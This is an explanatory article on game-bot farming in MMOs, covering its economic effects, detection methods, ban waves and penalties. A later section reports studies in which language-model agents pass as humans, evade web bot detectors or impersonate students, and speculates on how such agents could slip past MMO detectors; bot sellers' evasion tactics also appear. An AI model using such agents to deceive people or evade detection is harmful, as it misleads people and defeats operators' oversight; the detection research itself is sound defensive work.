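Farming for real money can crowd out other players, a problem MUD builders also had with autohunting scripts. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist listed crowding among the harms of the trade, since professionals could come close to monopolising the most valuable resources. In *Old School RuneScape*, bots overran much of the Wilderness, an area where players can attack each other. GamesRadar+ reported that some players tried to clear out the bots by killing them. Those players said the bots' owners then got them muted or banned by filing many false reports.

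Crowding makes inflation milder. Suppose the 500 bots in the example take 0.8 million of their 1 million gold from monsters that people would otherwise have killed. The bots then add only 0.2 million to the daily total, and with fixed sinks the gold in the game grows by 0.3 million a day instead of 1.1 million. But the average person now earns 120 gold a day instead of 200. Prices may barely change even though people have lost two fifths of their income.

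### Heeks's case against the inflation story

Heeks thought players and researchers had blamed gold farmers for inflation too readily. In a 2008 paper, he judged their effect on a game's economy to be "fractional; possibly even marginal", and the link to inflation "not proven".

Heeks's main argument was that farmers do what other players do, so if they mine an ore vein that someone else would have mined, they divert wealth without adding any. He pointed out that players' complaints about stolen kills support this. He also noted that farmers lower prices by bringing many items into the game, and that they are a small minority of players.

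The minority argument is weak for bots because the amount of gold made depends more on hours played than on the number of characters. In the example, under 5% of the characters made a third of the gold. The substitution argument is better, but its strength varies by location, since bots mostly take gold from others in crowded hunting grounds and add to the total in empty ones.

Heeks's argument about the operator is stronger, since the operator controls every way money enters and leaves the game. The rise in *World of Warcraft* earnings shows how much influence an operator can have. If the 10,000 players in the example earned 600 gold an hour instead of 100, they would create an extra 10 million gold a day, ten times what the bots add. Real players did not all gain that much, and the increase partly reflects higher-level characters and better technique. But a single update can clearly change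 the money supply more than a large number of bots can.

Heeks also looked at prices. In *EVE Online* they fell between October 2005 and June 2007, although farmers were active there. A basket of *RuneScape* goods cost 5% more in November 2009 than in September 2006. Its price fell until late 2007, while farmers were probably busier, and rose after a redesign made farming harder. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues later found similar stability in *Old School RuneScape*, where average prices moved by no more than 5% between April and August 2022. The game did have bots, since Jagex banned 6.9 million accounts the next year.

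These figures are evidence against the claim that bots always cause noticeable inflation. Bots may still have had an effect, because prices might have fallen further without bots. Items in many games never wear out, so they pile up and get cheaper, and new expansions make old equipment less desirable. Bots that gather materials would also lower a price index, even while other bots were adding gold.

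Much of the confusion about farming's effect on game economies comes from mixing up the price of a sword in gold with the price of gold in dollars. Across eight games, the dollar price of game currency fell by about 85% on average between June 2005 and November 2009, though a player who never bought gold might not have noticed. Heeks attributed the fall mainly to competition among farmers.

### Prices when the farmers stop

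Farmers influence the dollar price of game currency. Heeks cited reports that the price jumped in many games around the Chinese New Year, when many farmers were on holiday. The currency of *EVE Online* gained 72% against the dollar during a purge of farmers in 2009, though such gains tended to be temporary.

There is less evidence about prices inside the games. In 2026 Jagex banned bots in *Old School RuneScape* much faster than before. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reported on 2 June that the company had closed more than 6.2 million accounts that year, or about 285,000 a week, compared with 133,000 a week in 2023. The prices of items heavily farmed by bots had risen by 40% to 90%, and hunting grounds that bots used to fill were empty.

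The bans had also destroyed trillions of gold, which on its own should have lowered prices. The prices of these goods rose instead, which suggests that the loss of the bots' output had a larger effect. If the bans caused the whole rise, the bots had been keeping prices 29% to 47% below their later level, and people who gathered the same goods had been losing a similar share of their earnings.

Notebookcheck quoted two YouTubers who follow the game's bots and markets, but gave no prices for individual items. It also didn't compare the botted items with similar ones that bots had left alone. Some of the prices could have risen because of game updates, or because traders expected the bans to last and bought up stock. The price increase may not last, because some bot farmers had only paused and were keeping large numbers of spare accounts.

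Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues studied a different policy, in something closer to a controlled test. Jagex used the proceeds of its trading tax to buy certain high-level items from players and delete them, and the researchers compared these items with a control group that Jagex did not buy. The deletions raised the price of the chosen items without reducing trade in them. This supports the idea that a change in supply moves prices in such a market, whether the operator deletes items or bans the bots that gather them. The black-market price of gold hardly changed, even though the tax fell on bot farmers who sold their goods through the exchange. Comparing botted and unbotted items in the same way would make the 2026 figures much more informative.

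### Do bots drive people away?

Operators often justify bans by saying that bots make customers leave, which is plausible. Inflation can make equipment too expensive for new players. Some research that Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues reviewed also found that players who accumulate a lot of wealth are less likely to quit. If so, bots that reduce players' earnings could make them more likely to leave.

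The direct evidence is limited. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues cited the economist Jun Sok Huhh, who pointed to the decline of *Lineage II* as a sign that real-money trading can drive players away. But MMOs lose players for many reasons, including the game's age and new competitors, so one game's decline doesn't show which was responsible. The same review cited research suggesting that the trade can benefit operators, and some customers may stay only because they can pay to skip the dull parts.

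*Old School RuneScape* had suffered from bots for years, yet PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape began when a dev 'found the 2007 server'* reported that it was setting subscriber records 13 years after its launch. This seems to count against the view that bots soon empty a game. But some of those subscribers may be bots, since farmers pay for membership when it gives them access to better hunting grounds, so the total could rise while people were leaving. To find out, an operator would have to remove the accounts it later identified as bots from the count and check whether people who had played in the most crowded areas quit sooner than similar players elsewhere.

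## Telling bots from people, 2006 to 2026

In the early 2000s, game operators looked for bots by having staff known as game masters chat with suspicious characters. This took a lot of labour in a game with millions of players, and Chen and colleagues pointed out that it could also offend innocent people. Puzzles that only humans could solve would have interrupted everyone's game, and anti-cheating software missed bots that replaced the game client. Researchers therefore looked for signs of automation in data that play already produced.

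### Timing and movement

Chen and colleagues first presented their method for *Ragnarok Online* in 2006. It used only the timing of packets between player and server. They tested it on their recordings of four people and the bots Kore and DreamRO. Kore ran on a timer that ticked 16 times a second, so most of the gaps between its packets were multiples of a sixteenth of a second. The people's gaps were much more random. People also sent fewer commands when the connection was slow, while the bots usually did not.

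Combining two tests gave the best results. When the system called a player a bot only if both tests flagged the player, it never mistook a person for a bot and was right 90% of the time. When a flag from either test was enough, it missed fewer than 1% of the bots and was right 95% of the time. Each verdict covered one segment of a recording, so many verdicts were about the same four people.

Chen and colleagues expected bot makers to respond by imitating human timing, and they simulated a bot that paused as irregularly as a person. It could fool some of the tests, but it took about four times as long to do the same work. Such a bot would have to survive about four times as long to earn back the cost of its account. Detection can therefore reduce a farm's income even when it fails to catch the bots.

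Movement can also reveal bots. On one map of the shooting game *Quake 2*, people explored almost everywhere but avoided the open plaza in the middle, where opponents could easily hit them. Bots often stayed in the plaza, and one never went to a corner of the map that people visited. A program that measured pauses, speed, detours and turns over 200 seconds of play could tell people from three kinds of bot at least 95% of the time. However, the human recordings came from players who had chosen to publish them, often to show off their skill, so beginners may have been rare.

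### Repeated actions and social life

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, looked for repetition in whatever a character did. Their method split a week of play into five-minute windows and counted each type of event in each window, such as kills or trades. It then reduced each window to a single number, which is 1 when all types of event are equally common and lower when a few types dominate. If σ is the standard deviation of these numbers over the week, the character's self-similarity is

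*H* = 1 − σ ÷ 2.

Suppose the game records only kills, loot and chat. A bot with 10 kills, 10 pieces of loot and no chat in every window gets 0.82 each time, so σ is 0 and *H* is 1. A person who alternates between windows like these and windows of only chat gets 0.82 and 0.58, which makes σ 0.12 and *H* 0.94. An idle character also has a high *H*, so the researchers combined *H* with other measures, including time played, level and number of trades.

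The researchers tested the method on the NCSOFT games *Lineage*, *Aion* and *Blade & Soul*. Two or three invisible game masters watched each character and independently judged whether it was a bot. The researchers kept only the characters on which the game masters agreed, 650 bots and 549 people. In tests on a few hundred characters per game, the system rated a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person 94% to 99% of the time. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because leaving out disputed characters removes the hardest cases.

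NCSOFT deployed the system and blocked more than 15,000 bot users. The system could miss people who played for a few hours and then switched on a bot, because a week's data mixed human and bot play. It also missed many bots that played for less than 10 hours a week on one new server. Lee and colleagues had assumed that such bots could not earn enough to cover their subscriptions. A *Lineage* subscription cost $25 a month, or about 6 million gold, so a bot earning 50,000 gold an hour had to run for 120 hours a month to break even. But gold on the new server sold for at least ten times as much, which cut the break-even point to 12 hours a month.

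In 2016, Kang, Jeong and colleagues combined many more signals in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*. They used 88 days of *Aion* logs from 2010, covering 49,739 characters, 7,702 of which the company had identified as bots. People almost never harvested more than 1,000 items in a day, while 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000. Bots also stayed in hunting parties for longer, usually with the same few partners.

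To measure how varied a character's social life was, Kang and colleagues took the share *p* of its interactions that fell into each of seven types, such as trading, whispering and guild activity, and calculated

variety = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

A character scores 0 if it only trades and 0.69 if it splits its interactions evenly between trading and whispering. People averaged 0.84 and bots 0.43.

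The best classifier used 62 measures and agreed with the company's labels for 96.06% of characters. That is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every character human would have matched about 85% of the labels. Of the characters the classifier flagged as bots, the company had labelled 95.6% as bots (precision), but the classifier flagged only 74.2% of all labelled bots (recall).

### Following the money

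A farmer can reprogram a bot to move or chat differently, but the gold still has to reach a buyer. Woo, Kwon and colleagues (2011), in *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?*, used this to look for whole farming networks. They took a month of trades from one of *Aion*'s 41 servers and picked out those where one character gave gold to another and got nothing in return. These gifts made up 1.9% of trades but 62.2% of the money traded, or about $62,500 out of $100,600.

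The pattern of gifts matched the division of labour on farms, with producers sending gold to a few brokers, who passed it on to many buyers. In the two largest clusters, 86.3% of characters only received gifts, 10.8% only gave them and 2.9% did both. Woo and colleagues thought that 93.4% of the gifted money was probably connected with real-money trading, but they had not yet checked this against bans, and friends also give each other gold. Even where the method correctly identifies real-money trading, it doesn't show which characters are bots, because the buyers are ordinary players and a farm with hired workers moves its gold in much the same way as one that uses bots.

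*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 6 million transactions in *Lineage* over more than a year and compared its estimates with listings from two websites where people sold game goods for money. Professional sellers tended to form either long chains or stars, with hundreds of characters in a star trading only with the one in the middle. Over the period, a few large sellers came to dominate the market.

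*Show Me Your Account* applied the same idea to single characters. Its neural network used nine measures of a character's wealth over time as input, including its cash, its number of items and the value of what it sent and received by mail. On *Aion* data from 2010, the network reached 94.7% accuracy, 92.2% precision and 98.3% recall. The paper suggests using it to list suspects for further checks, since blocking normal players would anger them.

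### Accuracy according to whom?

These accuracy figures measure agreement with a company's labels, which miss the bots it never caught. If a game has 100 bots and the operator has banned 80, a perfect detector flags all 100 but scores only 80% precision, because the other 20 are labeled as people. A detector that reproduces the operator's decisions flags only the 80 and scores 100%.

Kang and colleagues acknowledged that their list of bots was incomplete. When they checked the players presumed human whom their classifier had flagged, they found some harvesting bots and party bots. They also suggested that some of the listed bots the classifier had missed were people who used a bot only occasionally. Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers treat every disagreement between the list and the classifier as a mistake in the list, no result can count against the classifier.

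Labels can also wrongly mark people as bots. Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Understand Watchdogs*, used *Aion* data from the same period and reported that NCSOFT had corrected some labels after customers complained and the company found that they were not bots. Time played per day was the most influential measure in one of their two models, so enthusiasts who play for most of the day risk looking like bots. Park and colleagues tried treating these players as a third group. Lee and colleagues had game masters watch characters, which makes labels less dependent on past bans but is slow and still relies on the staff's idea of what a bot looks like.

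### How accurate tests flag so many people

Even with perfect labels, a detector can flag many people by mistake, because most players are people. Suppose a game has 1 million accounts, 5% of them bots, and the detector classifies 96% of bots and 96% of people correctly. It flags 48,000 of the 50,000 bots and 38,000 of the 950,000 people, so about 44% of the flagged accounts belong to people.

In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are bots, *d* the share of bots that the test catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then

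share of people among flagged accounts = (1 − *b*)*f* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, and researchers often test on samples with a far higher share of bots than a typical game might have. The three figures in *Show Me Your Account* imply that about half of its test cases were bots and that the network wrongly flagged around 9% of people. In a game with 5% bots, more than 60% of the characters it flagged would be people, compared with 8% in the test. Kang and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged a smaller share of people, and about 15% of its sample were bots. In a game with 5% bots, the share of people among the characters it flagged would rise from 4% to roughly 14%.

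In the example with a million accounts, the test could wrongly flag only about 485 people, a false-positive rate near 0.05%, if 99% of flagged accounts were to be bots. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a researcher would need to test about 6,000 people without a mistake. Chen and colleagues' test made no mistakes with people, but they tried it on only four, which is too few to establish such a low rate.

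A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another 96% test on the flagged accounts would then leave 46,080 bots and 1,520 people, so people would make up only about 3%. In practice the mistakes overlap, because someone who hunts the same monsters for 14 hours a day may fail both tests. The second check should therefore use different evidence. Lee and colleagues checked whether a suspect account shared an internet address with known bots and whether it had a record of payments.

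### NCSOFT's list of suspects

NCSOFT's recent systems look for groups of similar characters and leave the final decision to people. *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) describes a system for detecting bots that raise new characters to a useful level. For each character, it lists the minutes spent reaching each level, up to level 50. Bots that follow the same efficient route produce almost the same list. Three such bots might each take about 3, 5, 9 and 14 minutes over four levels, while a person takes 4, 21, 8 and 55.

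A neural network turns each list into a point in an abstract space, with similar lists close together. A clustering program then finds groups of at least three points that lie close together and ignores isolated points. The researchers set a different threshold for "close" in each game, based on the usual distance between neighbouring points. The system doesn't need to learn from past bans, so it can find a group of bots unlike any the company has caught before.

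Son and Kim then gave the groups to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, along with the original level-up times and written criteria for deciding whether a character should face a penalty. They instructed it to compare the times, look for a shared structure and remove any character that seemed to belong to a person. They also tried giving GPT-4o the raw logs without grouping the characters first, but there was too much text for the model and the answers were unreliable.

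They trained the system on three months of data from three mobile games, each with about 200,000 daily players, and tested it on the first two weeks of 2025. They had no confirmed list of bots to check the results against, so they measured whether the members of a group shared login details. A score of 1 means shared details link the whole group, which suggests a single owner. Higher scores mean the group splits into more unconnected parts.

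| Game | Characters flagged per day, before GPT-4o | After GPT-4o | Login score before | Login score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 92 | 50 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| G2 | 72 | 47 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| G3 | 130 | 84 | 1.81 | 1.41 |

GPT-4o removed between a third and nearly half of the suspects, and the remaining groups were more closely linked. Some of this improvement may come from the groups' smaller size, since a smaller group has fewer members who could be unconnected. Son and Kim did not report how many of the removed characters belonged to people, or how many of the remaining ones did.

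A game master then checks a chart of the remaining characters' progress before finalising any penalty. The curves of true bots lie almost on top of each other, and a person's curve stands out. NCSOFT keeps this step partly for legal reasons. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that a wrongly banned player may sue. The owner of a real bot may also sue, and the case could set a bad precedent if the company cannot explain how it identified the bot. Reviewers need to be able to see and describe the evidence, which is difficult with a detector that only gives a probability.

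That paper described a companion system for finding characters that move together. It records where each character is every minute of the day and looks for groups of four or more with similar routes. Ordinary measures of distance work poorly because a character can teleport from a village to a distant hunting ground, so the system learns which areas players tend to visit one after another and treats those as close. Reviewers see each group as rows of colour showing where its members were throughout the day.

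*A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper version that has been running since late 2024. The wider system now covers seven games. In tests on two of them, 91% and 85% of the groups the cheaper version found at its strictest setting met the company's own criteria. A looser setting flagged about three times as many characters, and the share of groups meeting the criteria fell to 84% and 80%. The company almost always uses the strictest setting because catching the extra bots isn't worth the effort of dealing with false positives. The criteria are secret and include past penalties, so these figures partly measure agreement with the company.

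Reviewers found it especially useful to compare movement with trades. A player who hunts in the same place as a group of bots is unlikely to pay the account that collects their gold. Reviewers looked at groups whose members had recently bought items at suspiciously high prices, a common way to hand over gold. In one game, at least two members had paid the account that received the most money in about 80% of these groups, compared with 1% to 2% of random groups. In the other game, the figures were 70% to 75% and 17% to 18%.

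Bots were harder to identify in the second game because it has an official auto-hunt mode, which can keep a person's character in one spot for hours. Staying near other characters in that game is not evidence of cheating, so reviewers also have to compare login times and detailed movements. When a game allows some automation, its customers behave more like bots, so detectors have fewer differences to rely on.

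### Agents that play and talk like people

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) surveys what makes bots easy to recognise. They react too fast, aim too precisely, repeat mistakes and rarely do anything just for fun. In the tactical game *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, one bot killed its own teammate to hit the last enemy, who was behind that teammate. This won the match, but people usually avoid harming their own units.

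The researchers also trained a neural network to tell people from bots in that game, using records of about 93,000 matches. It scored 0.92 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.58 for an earlier, simpler model, but it mistook 19% of the human players for bots. The bots were built to play well and chose their moves by searching through possible continuations. An agent that learns from human play could be much harder to spot.

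Świechowski and Ślęzak suggested that bots are easier to detect in games where a human-like player is harder to build, and invited others to test this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a bot has almost no opportunity to behave differently from a person. By the same reasoning, an operator may learn little from watching a character repeatedly kill the same monster, and more from how it shops, explores and treats its friends.

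Tests from 2026 suggest that some agents already pass as people in limited settings. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), participants correctly identified a chess-playing model in only 39% of trials, compared with 72% for a version that put its chess knowledge into words. When both players were human, participants correctly said so 83% of the time, which suggests that they were not simply guessing.

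Detectors can have similar trouble on websites. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested language-model agents that operated an ordinary web browser. Two neural networks trained to separate bots from people classed 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents as human. The agents were still distinguishable because they paused before acting, while the model generated its next action. They fitted neither of the detectors' two categories well, so operators may need to train new detectors on examples of agents.

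Conversation is no longer a reliable test either, but people who know each other have an advantage. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three to five middle-school students chatted anonymously with an equal number of language-model impostors. Each impostor imitated one student, using personal details and copying the student's writing style. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to remove.

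The students got better with practice, even though the impostors later had more personal information to use. At first the students relied mostly on wording, and later they made more use of what they knew about each other. The impostors ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might have done better. Schumacher and colleagues cited an experiment in which close friends and relatives failed to recognise an imitation 44% of the time. A game master who has never met the player has no shared memories to ask about, and would probably do worse.

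None of these studies tested language-model agents against the detectors that MMOs use, so it is uncertain how well those detectors would work. Varying a character's actions would lower its self-similarity, but in Lee and colleagues' data, the characters that repeated themselves most also tended to earn the most gold. A farmer who used this disguise would thus earn less, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation. Many accounts running the same model might also make similar choices, which could expose them as a group.

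The evidence from trades should hold up best, because a farmer who switches to language-model agents still needs to collect the gold and deliver it to customers. But it would not help detect an agent that plays as a companion, or one that takes over a person's character for an hour. Such an agent might have nothing to sell and no other accounts to resemble, and its owner may play the same character for the rest of the evening.

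## Bans, lawsuits and criminal penalties, 2007 to 2026

In *On Crimes and Punishments in Virtual Worlds*, De Paoli and Kerr (2011) studied what players of *Tibia* thought of how its operator, CipSoft, dealt with the bot owners it caught. *Tibia* was a fantasy MMO with about 300,000 players. De Paoli and Kerr followed its forums from January 2009 to June 2010 and played the game for at least six hours a week during the first six months.

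### Tibia's one-month ban

At the start of the study, a *Tibia* player caught using a bot got a one-month ban and a final warning that lasted six months. If the player broke the rules again during the warning, the account was deleted. Otherwise, the player's record was cleared when the warning expired, and the player kept every level and all the gold the bot had earned. Volunteers enforced the rules, and they could not keep up with everything that happened on more than 70 servers.

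Many players on the forums thought this penalty was too mild to work. One compared it to jailing a bank robber for a month and letting him keep the money. Others said honest players fell so far behind that they started using bots themselves, and CipSoft acknowledged that this was happening. De Paoli and Kerr cited Cesare Beccaria, who wrote in 1764 that a punishment works if it harms offenders more than they expect to gain, taking into account how likely they are to be punished and whether they lose the proceeds. In *Tibia*, punishment was uncertain, and players who were punished kept what their bots had earned.

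In January 2008 a player called Shelbz started a forum thread named "Delete Botters", which grew to 250 pages. Some players wanted CipSoft to delete accounts at the first offence. Others wanted it to take away levels and gold, to delete only the character that had used the bot, or to make the final warning permanent. Several suspected that CipSoft was lenient because bot users paid for premium accounts. One replied that the company was also losing honest customers who were tired of playing alongside bots.

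CipSoft introduced an automatic detection tool in January 2009 and began banning about 5,000 accounts a month. A year later it made the final warning permanent, so that a second offence at any time led to deletion of the account. Players had proposed this change, and it let the company keep customers who stopped botting after one ban. Bot users still kept their gains. The new rule also covered accounts already on a six-month warning, and some players objected to a harsher penalty for something done under the old rules.

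De Paoli and Kerr show that players helped to change the rules, but they did not measure how many bots there were before and after the change. Their evidence comes from forum posts, and the people who chose to post were probably angrier about bots than the average player.

### What bot sellers learned from a ban wave

De Paoli and Kerr also read bot sellers' forums for *We Will Always Be One Step Ahead of Them* (2010), which followed two companies, BlackD and NGSoft, that openly sold *Tibia* bots. A year's licence for BlackD's bot cost €10. After the first mass ban, 34 of the 107 people who answered a poll on BlackD's forum said they had stopped using bots because of it. The respondents were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that the ban frightened some customers.

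CipSoft refused to say how its tool worked, so the sellers had to guess. BlackD suggested that the game might be reporting which programs players had installed, or that CipSoft was searching chat logs for the names of bots. Customers soon found evidence against the second theory. One had mentioned bots in chat thousands of times without a ban, and another had lost an account without ever mentioning them.

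BlackD then released a version that behaved less regularly and hid its name on the computer. It asked customers to try it on new characters and see what happened on "the next mass ban day". In March, some of those characters were banned too. After a third wave in April, BlackD advised customers not to use bots on their main characters, though they could still farm gold on a separate account and transfer it.

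BlackD's trouble shows why operators ban in waves. If CipSoft had closed each account as soon as it detected a bot, BlackD could have changed one feature in the morning and perhaps known by evening whether the change worked. Because CipSoft banned in monthly waves, BlackD got results only once a month and could not easily tell which of a customer's actions had led to a ban. A seller can learn faster by testing several versions at once on different accounts, but it still has to wait for the next wave. But a bot that the operator detects the day after a wave can go on farming for another month.

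By the time of the 2010 paper, CipSoft had banned more than 45,000 accounts, and De Paoli and Kerr thought the sellers were losing. Even so, 5,000 bans a month came to only two or three a day on each server. BlackD's advice also suggested that players could live with the bans by risking only accounts they were willing to lose.

### EVE Online's Unholy Rage

CCP, the operator of *EVE Online*, carried out a larger mass ban in 2009. It spent months identifying accounts connected with real-money trading, banned about 3,000 of them in March as a test, and closed a little over 6,200 paying accounts at once on 22 June. *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009), CCP's report on the results, says that the closed accounts made up about 2% of active accounts, but the server's processing load per user fell by about 30%. It also says that asteroids bots had been stripping grew large again, and ordinary players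 began mining them.

*happy rage against bots day*, a post on a player's blog (nosygamer, 2012), reported that the weekly average number of accounts online fell from 31,707 to 27,333 in nine days, or 13.8%, and concluded that almost one in seven accounts online had been a bot. If the bans caused the whole fall, about 70% of the closed accounts had been online at any given moment. That is plausible for bots that ran nearly all day, although the start of summer may also have kept some people away.

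The price of one implant, an item that improves a character's abilities, almost doubled after the bans. It fell when some accounts that CCP had banned only temporarily, for research, came back and sold the implants they had stored. CCP then banned those accounts permanently. The number and total value of trades across the whole market fell by only about 10%.

CCP continued the operation and eventually issued more than 30,000 bans, many of them to repeat offenders. In December 2010, CCP admitted in *Raging on* that real-money trading continued and that it was still banning hundreds of accounts a week. Players were complaining about bots again. nosygamer called the operation a failure if its goal was to eliminate bots. GM Grimmi had also described a more modest goal, to make farming too expensive to continue, but CCP published no figures on farmers' costs to show how close it came.

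### RuneScape's bot-nuking day

Jagex combined bans with a change to *RuneScape*'s software. On 25 October 2011 it released an update called ClusterFlutterer, which disguised the game client's code so that bots could no longer read its internal data. Bots that read the screen could still work. The company had been preparing the update in secret since at least the start of the year, to give bot makers no time to adapt.

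The best-known figure from that day is 1.5 million bans, but its timing is uncertain. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* took it from a presentation by Jagex. However, Jagex's announcement *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* said before the update that the company had "recently" banned over 1.5 million accounts. The same announcement estimated that the update would disable 98% of bots, so that figure began as a forecast.

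PC Gamer also reported that player activity fell by 60%. This suggests that bots had been responsible for more than half of the activity, though delays caused by the update may have put some people off. But Jagex was offering bonus rewards that week, which would have attracted people.

According to the presentation, 100,000 to 200,000 new bot accounts appeared each day. At that rate, farmers could have replaced 1.5 million accounts in 8 to 15 days if the old bots had still worked. The change to the client was therefore probably more important than the bans.

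About one in ten of the banned accounts had a paid membership. According to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012), Jagex lost $750,000 a month in revenue from 150,000 paid accounts, or $5 each. *Tibia* players had suspected CipSoft of avoiding this kind of loss.

In an interview for Engadget's *Free for All* (2011), the Jagex executive Daniel Clough said the company believed botting would "not return in its current form". It did return in some form, and Jagex later announced that it had banned 20,000 paying farm accounts in a single night. In October 2017 it banned 237,923 bots in *Old School RuneScape*, a separate version of the game, according to Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017). That was about 54,000 a week, less than a fifth of the 2026 rate.

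### When a ban deters a farmer

If the operator has a chance *h* of banning an account each day, the account lasts 1 ÷ *h* days on average. For an account that costs *c* and earns *r* a day, the farmer's expected profit is then

profit = *r* ÷ *h* − *c*.

Bans deter the farmer only if the daily chance of a ban (*h*) is greater than the account's daily earnings (*r*) divided by its cost (*c*). For an account that costs $10 and earns $1 a day, that chance has to be above 10%, so the game's operator must catch the average account within 10 days. If it takes 30 days on average, the farmer makes a profit of $20 per account and can buy another.

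The same bans can deter an ordinary player. Someone whose main character would cost $500 to replace, and who gains $1 a day from a bot, would lose on average if the daily chance of a ban were above 0.2%, or one in 500. BlackD's advice to use secondary accounts makes sense because customers who followed it risked a cheap account instead of a $500 one.

Free accounts reduce *c* to the cost of setting them up. If that is 50 cents, a bot that earns $1 a day makes a profit even if its account lasts only one day. *EVE Online* required a subscription after a short trial until 2016, when CCP introduced a limited free version. In PCGamesN's *The war behind the scenes of Eve*, CCP staff said this had also helped people run bots. Thieves could try stolen passwords on years of abandoned accounts and, when one worked, no longer had to pay for game time.

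Clough denied that free access had added to *RuneScape*'s bot problem, saying that bots affect almost every MMO, free or paid. Free access could still have added to the problem by making bots cheaper to replace.

An operator can raise *c* without charging everyone a fee. The free shooting game *Delta Force* blocks cheaters' devices for a year, so they need a new device as well as a new account. In early 2026, NCSOFT took action against more than 1.5 million accounts in two weeks in the MMO *Lineage Classic*, but a later surge of bots still filled hunting grounds and left people waiting hours to log in. Inven Global's *Phased Introduction of Real-Name Authentication! Lineage Classic Strengthens Response to Abnormal Gameplay* reported that the company banned another 150,000 accounts and began checking players' real names. A real name is much harder to replace than an email address, though some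 of the abusive accounts already used stolen identities.

Seizing a banned account's gold can also help. If the operator deletes $5 worth of unsold gold when it bans the account in the example, the account has to last 15 days to break even instead of 10. Farmers can respond by moving their gold out every day.

NCSOFT plans to deduct currency traded for real money in its new MMO *AION 2*, even after a player has spent it. According to 2game.info's *AION 2のRMT処分に通貨の回収を追加へ 足りなければ残高マイナスも* (2026), the rule is due to take effect on 18 December. A character's balance can go below zero, and the character cannot sell on the market or move to another server until the player has earned the money back. A farmer could abandon the character, but a customer who bought gold for a favourite character would have to pay off the debt.

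Successful bans can also make farming more profitable for the farmers who escape them. During CCP's 2009 purge, the dollar price of *EVE Online*'s currency rose 72%. At the new price, a farmer who had earned $1 a day would have earned $1.72 for the same work, and could have recovered the cost of a $10 account in six days instead of ten.

Ban waves can give farmers time to earn back the price of an account before losing it. If an operator detects every bot but bans them only once a month, a farmer who opens a $10 account just after a wave can earn about $30 before the next one. The operator could reserve waves for bots found with new detection methods that it wants to keep secret, and quickly ban bots whose makers already know how it detects them.

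### What the ban counts of 2026 measure

Operators now publish large ban counts, sometimes every week. In *Delta Force*, which is not an MMO, players collect supplies and currency during matches, and farmers automate this. The operator's notice for 5 to 11 October 2026 listed 222,521 banned accounts and another 144,890 cases in which it only took away the gains (Kicevski, 2026, *Delta Force Issued 222,521 Economic-Security Account Bans for Oct. 5-11, 2026*). A month earlier, the weekly count had been 58,114. In the last full week of November, it was 137,160 (Kicevski, 2026, *Delta Force Banned 137,160 Accounts for Economic-Security Violations in One Week*).

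These numbers could mean that there were more bots in October, that detection had improved, or that farmers were replacing their accounts faster. An older weekly notice, quoted by Console & PC Gaming, listed only 1,558 bans for automated scripts. The counts differ about a hundredfold, but the game itself is unlikely to have changed that much in between.

Even a perfectly accurate count of bans is a poor measure of how many bots are left. For example, if farmers open 1,000 accounts a day and each account has a 10% chance of being banned every day, the number of bots will settle at 10,000, and the operator will ban 1,000 a day. If better detection raises the chance to 50%, the number of bots will fall to 2,000. The operator will ban more accounts at first, but will soon be back to 1,000 a day. In the long run, the count measures only how fast farmers open accounts.

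Counts from different games are even harder to compare, because operators count different things:

- *War Thunder*, a game of vehicle combat, reported 3,200 bans in November for bots and cheating software combined. Kicevski (2026), in *War Thunder Bans 3,200 Accounts for Bots and Cheat Software*, noted that they covered the period since the game's previous update on the subject.
- *AION 2* announced 162,393 restrictions in 16 notices between 11 October and 23 November. 2game.info, which added them up, pointed out that some accounts could appear twice and that NCSOFT may have lifted some restrictions later.
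- The shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite* reported 10,848 bans for cheating of all kinds over two weeks. Kicevski (2026), in *Arena Breakout*, warned against adding a further 5,398 listed simply as "Bans", because the notice did not explain what they were.

By 2018, CCP's staff had come to doubt ban counts. They told PCGamesN that they had long used them to measure success but weren't sure that this success had any effect, so they were now trying to measure how players felt. That measure can also mislead, because a well-publicised ban may cheer players up without removing many bots. PC Gamer's *EVE Online devs reveal harsher punishments for botters* observed that CCP gave little explanation of how it would catch more botters when it announced its new penalties.

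CCP's 2009 report used more informative measures, including server load, crowding and the prices of goods that bots produced. An operator could also publish how long a bot account survives on average, which is the 1 ÷ *h* in the formula and would show whether farming was still profitable. But an average based only on detected bots would be too short, because it leaves out bots the operator never finds.

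### Wrongful bans and appeals

If just 1% of the *AION 2* restrictions were mistakes, about 1,600 of them hit innocent players.

On 27 September 2012, soon after Jagex started using a new detection system called Botwatch in *RuneScape*, a fault caused the system to permanently ban thousands of innocent players with no right of appeal, according to the fan-run RuneScape Wiki. An automatic system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, so limiting how many bans it can issue per hour would reduce the damage.

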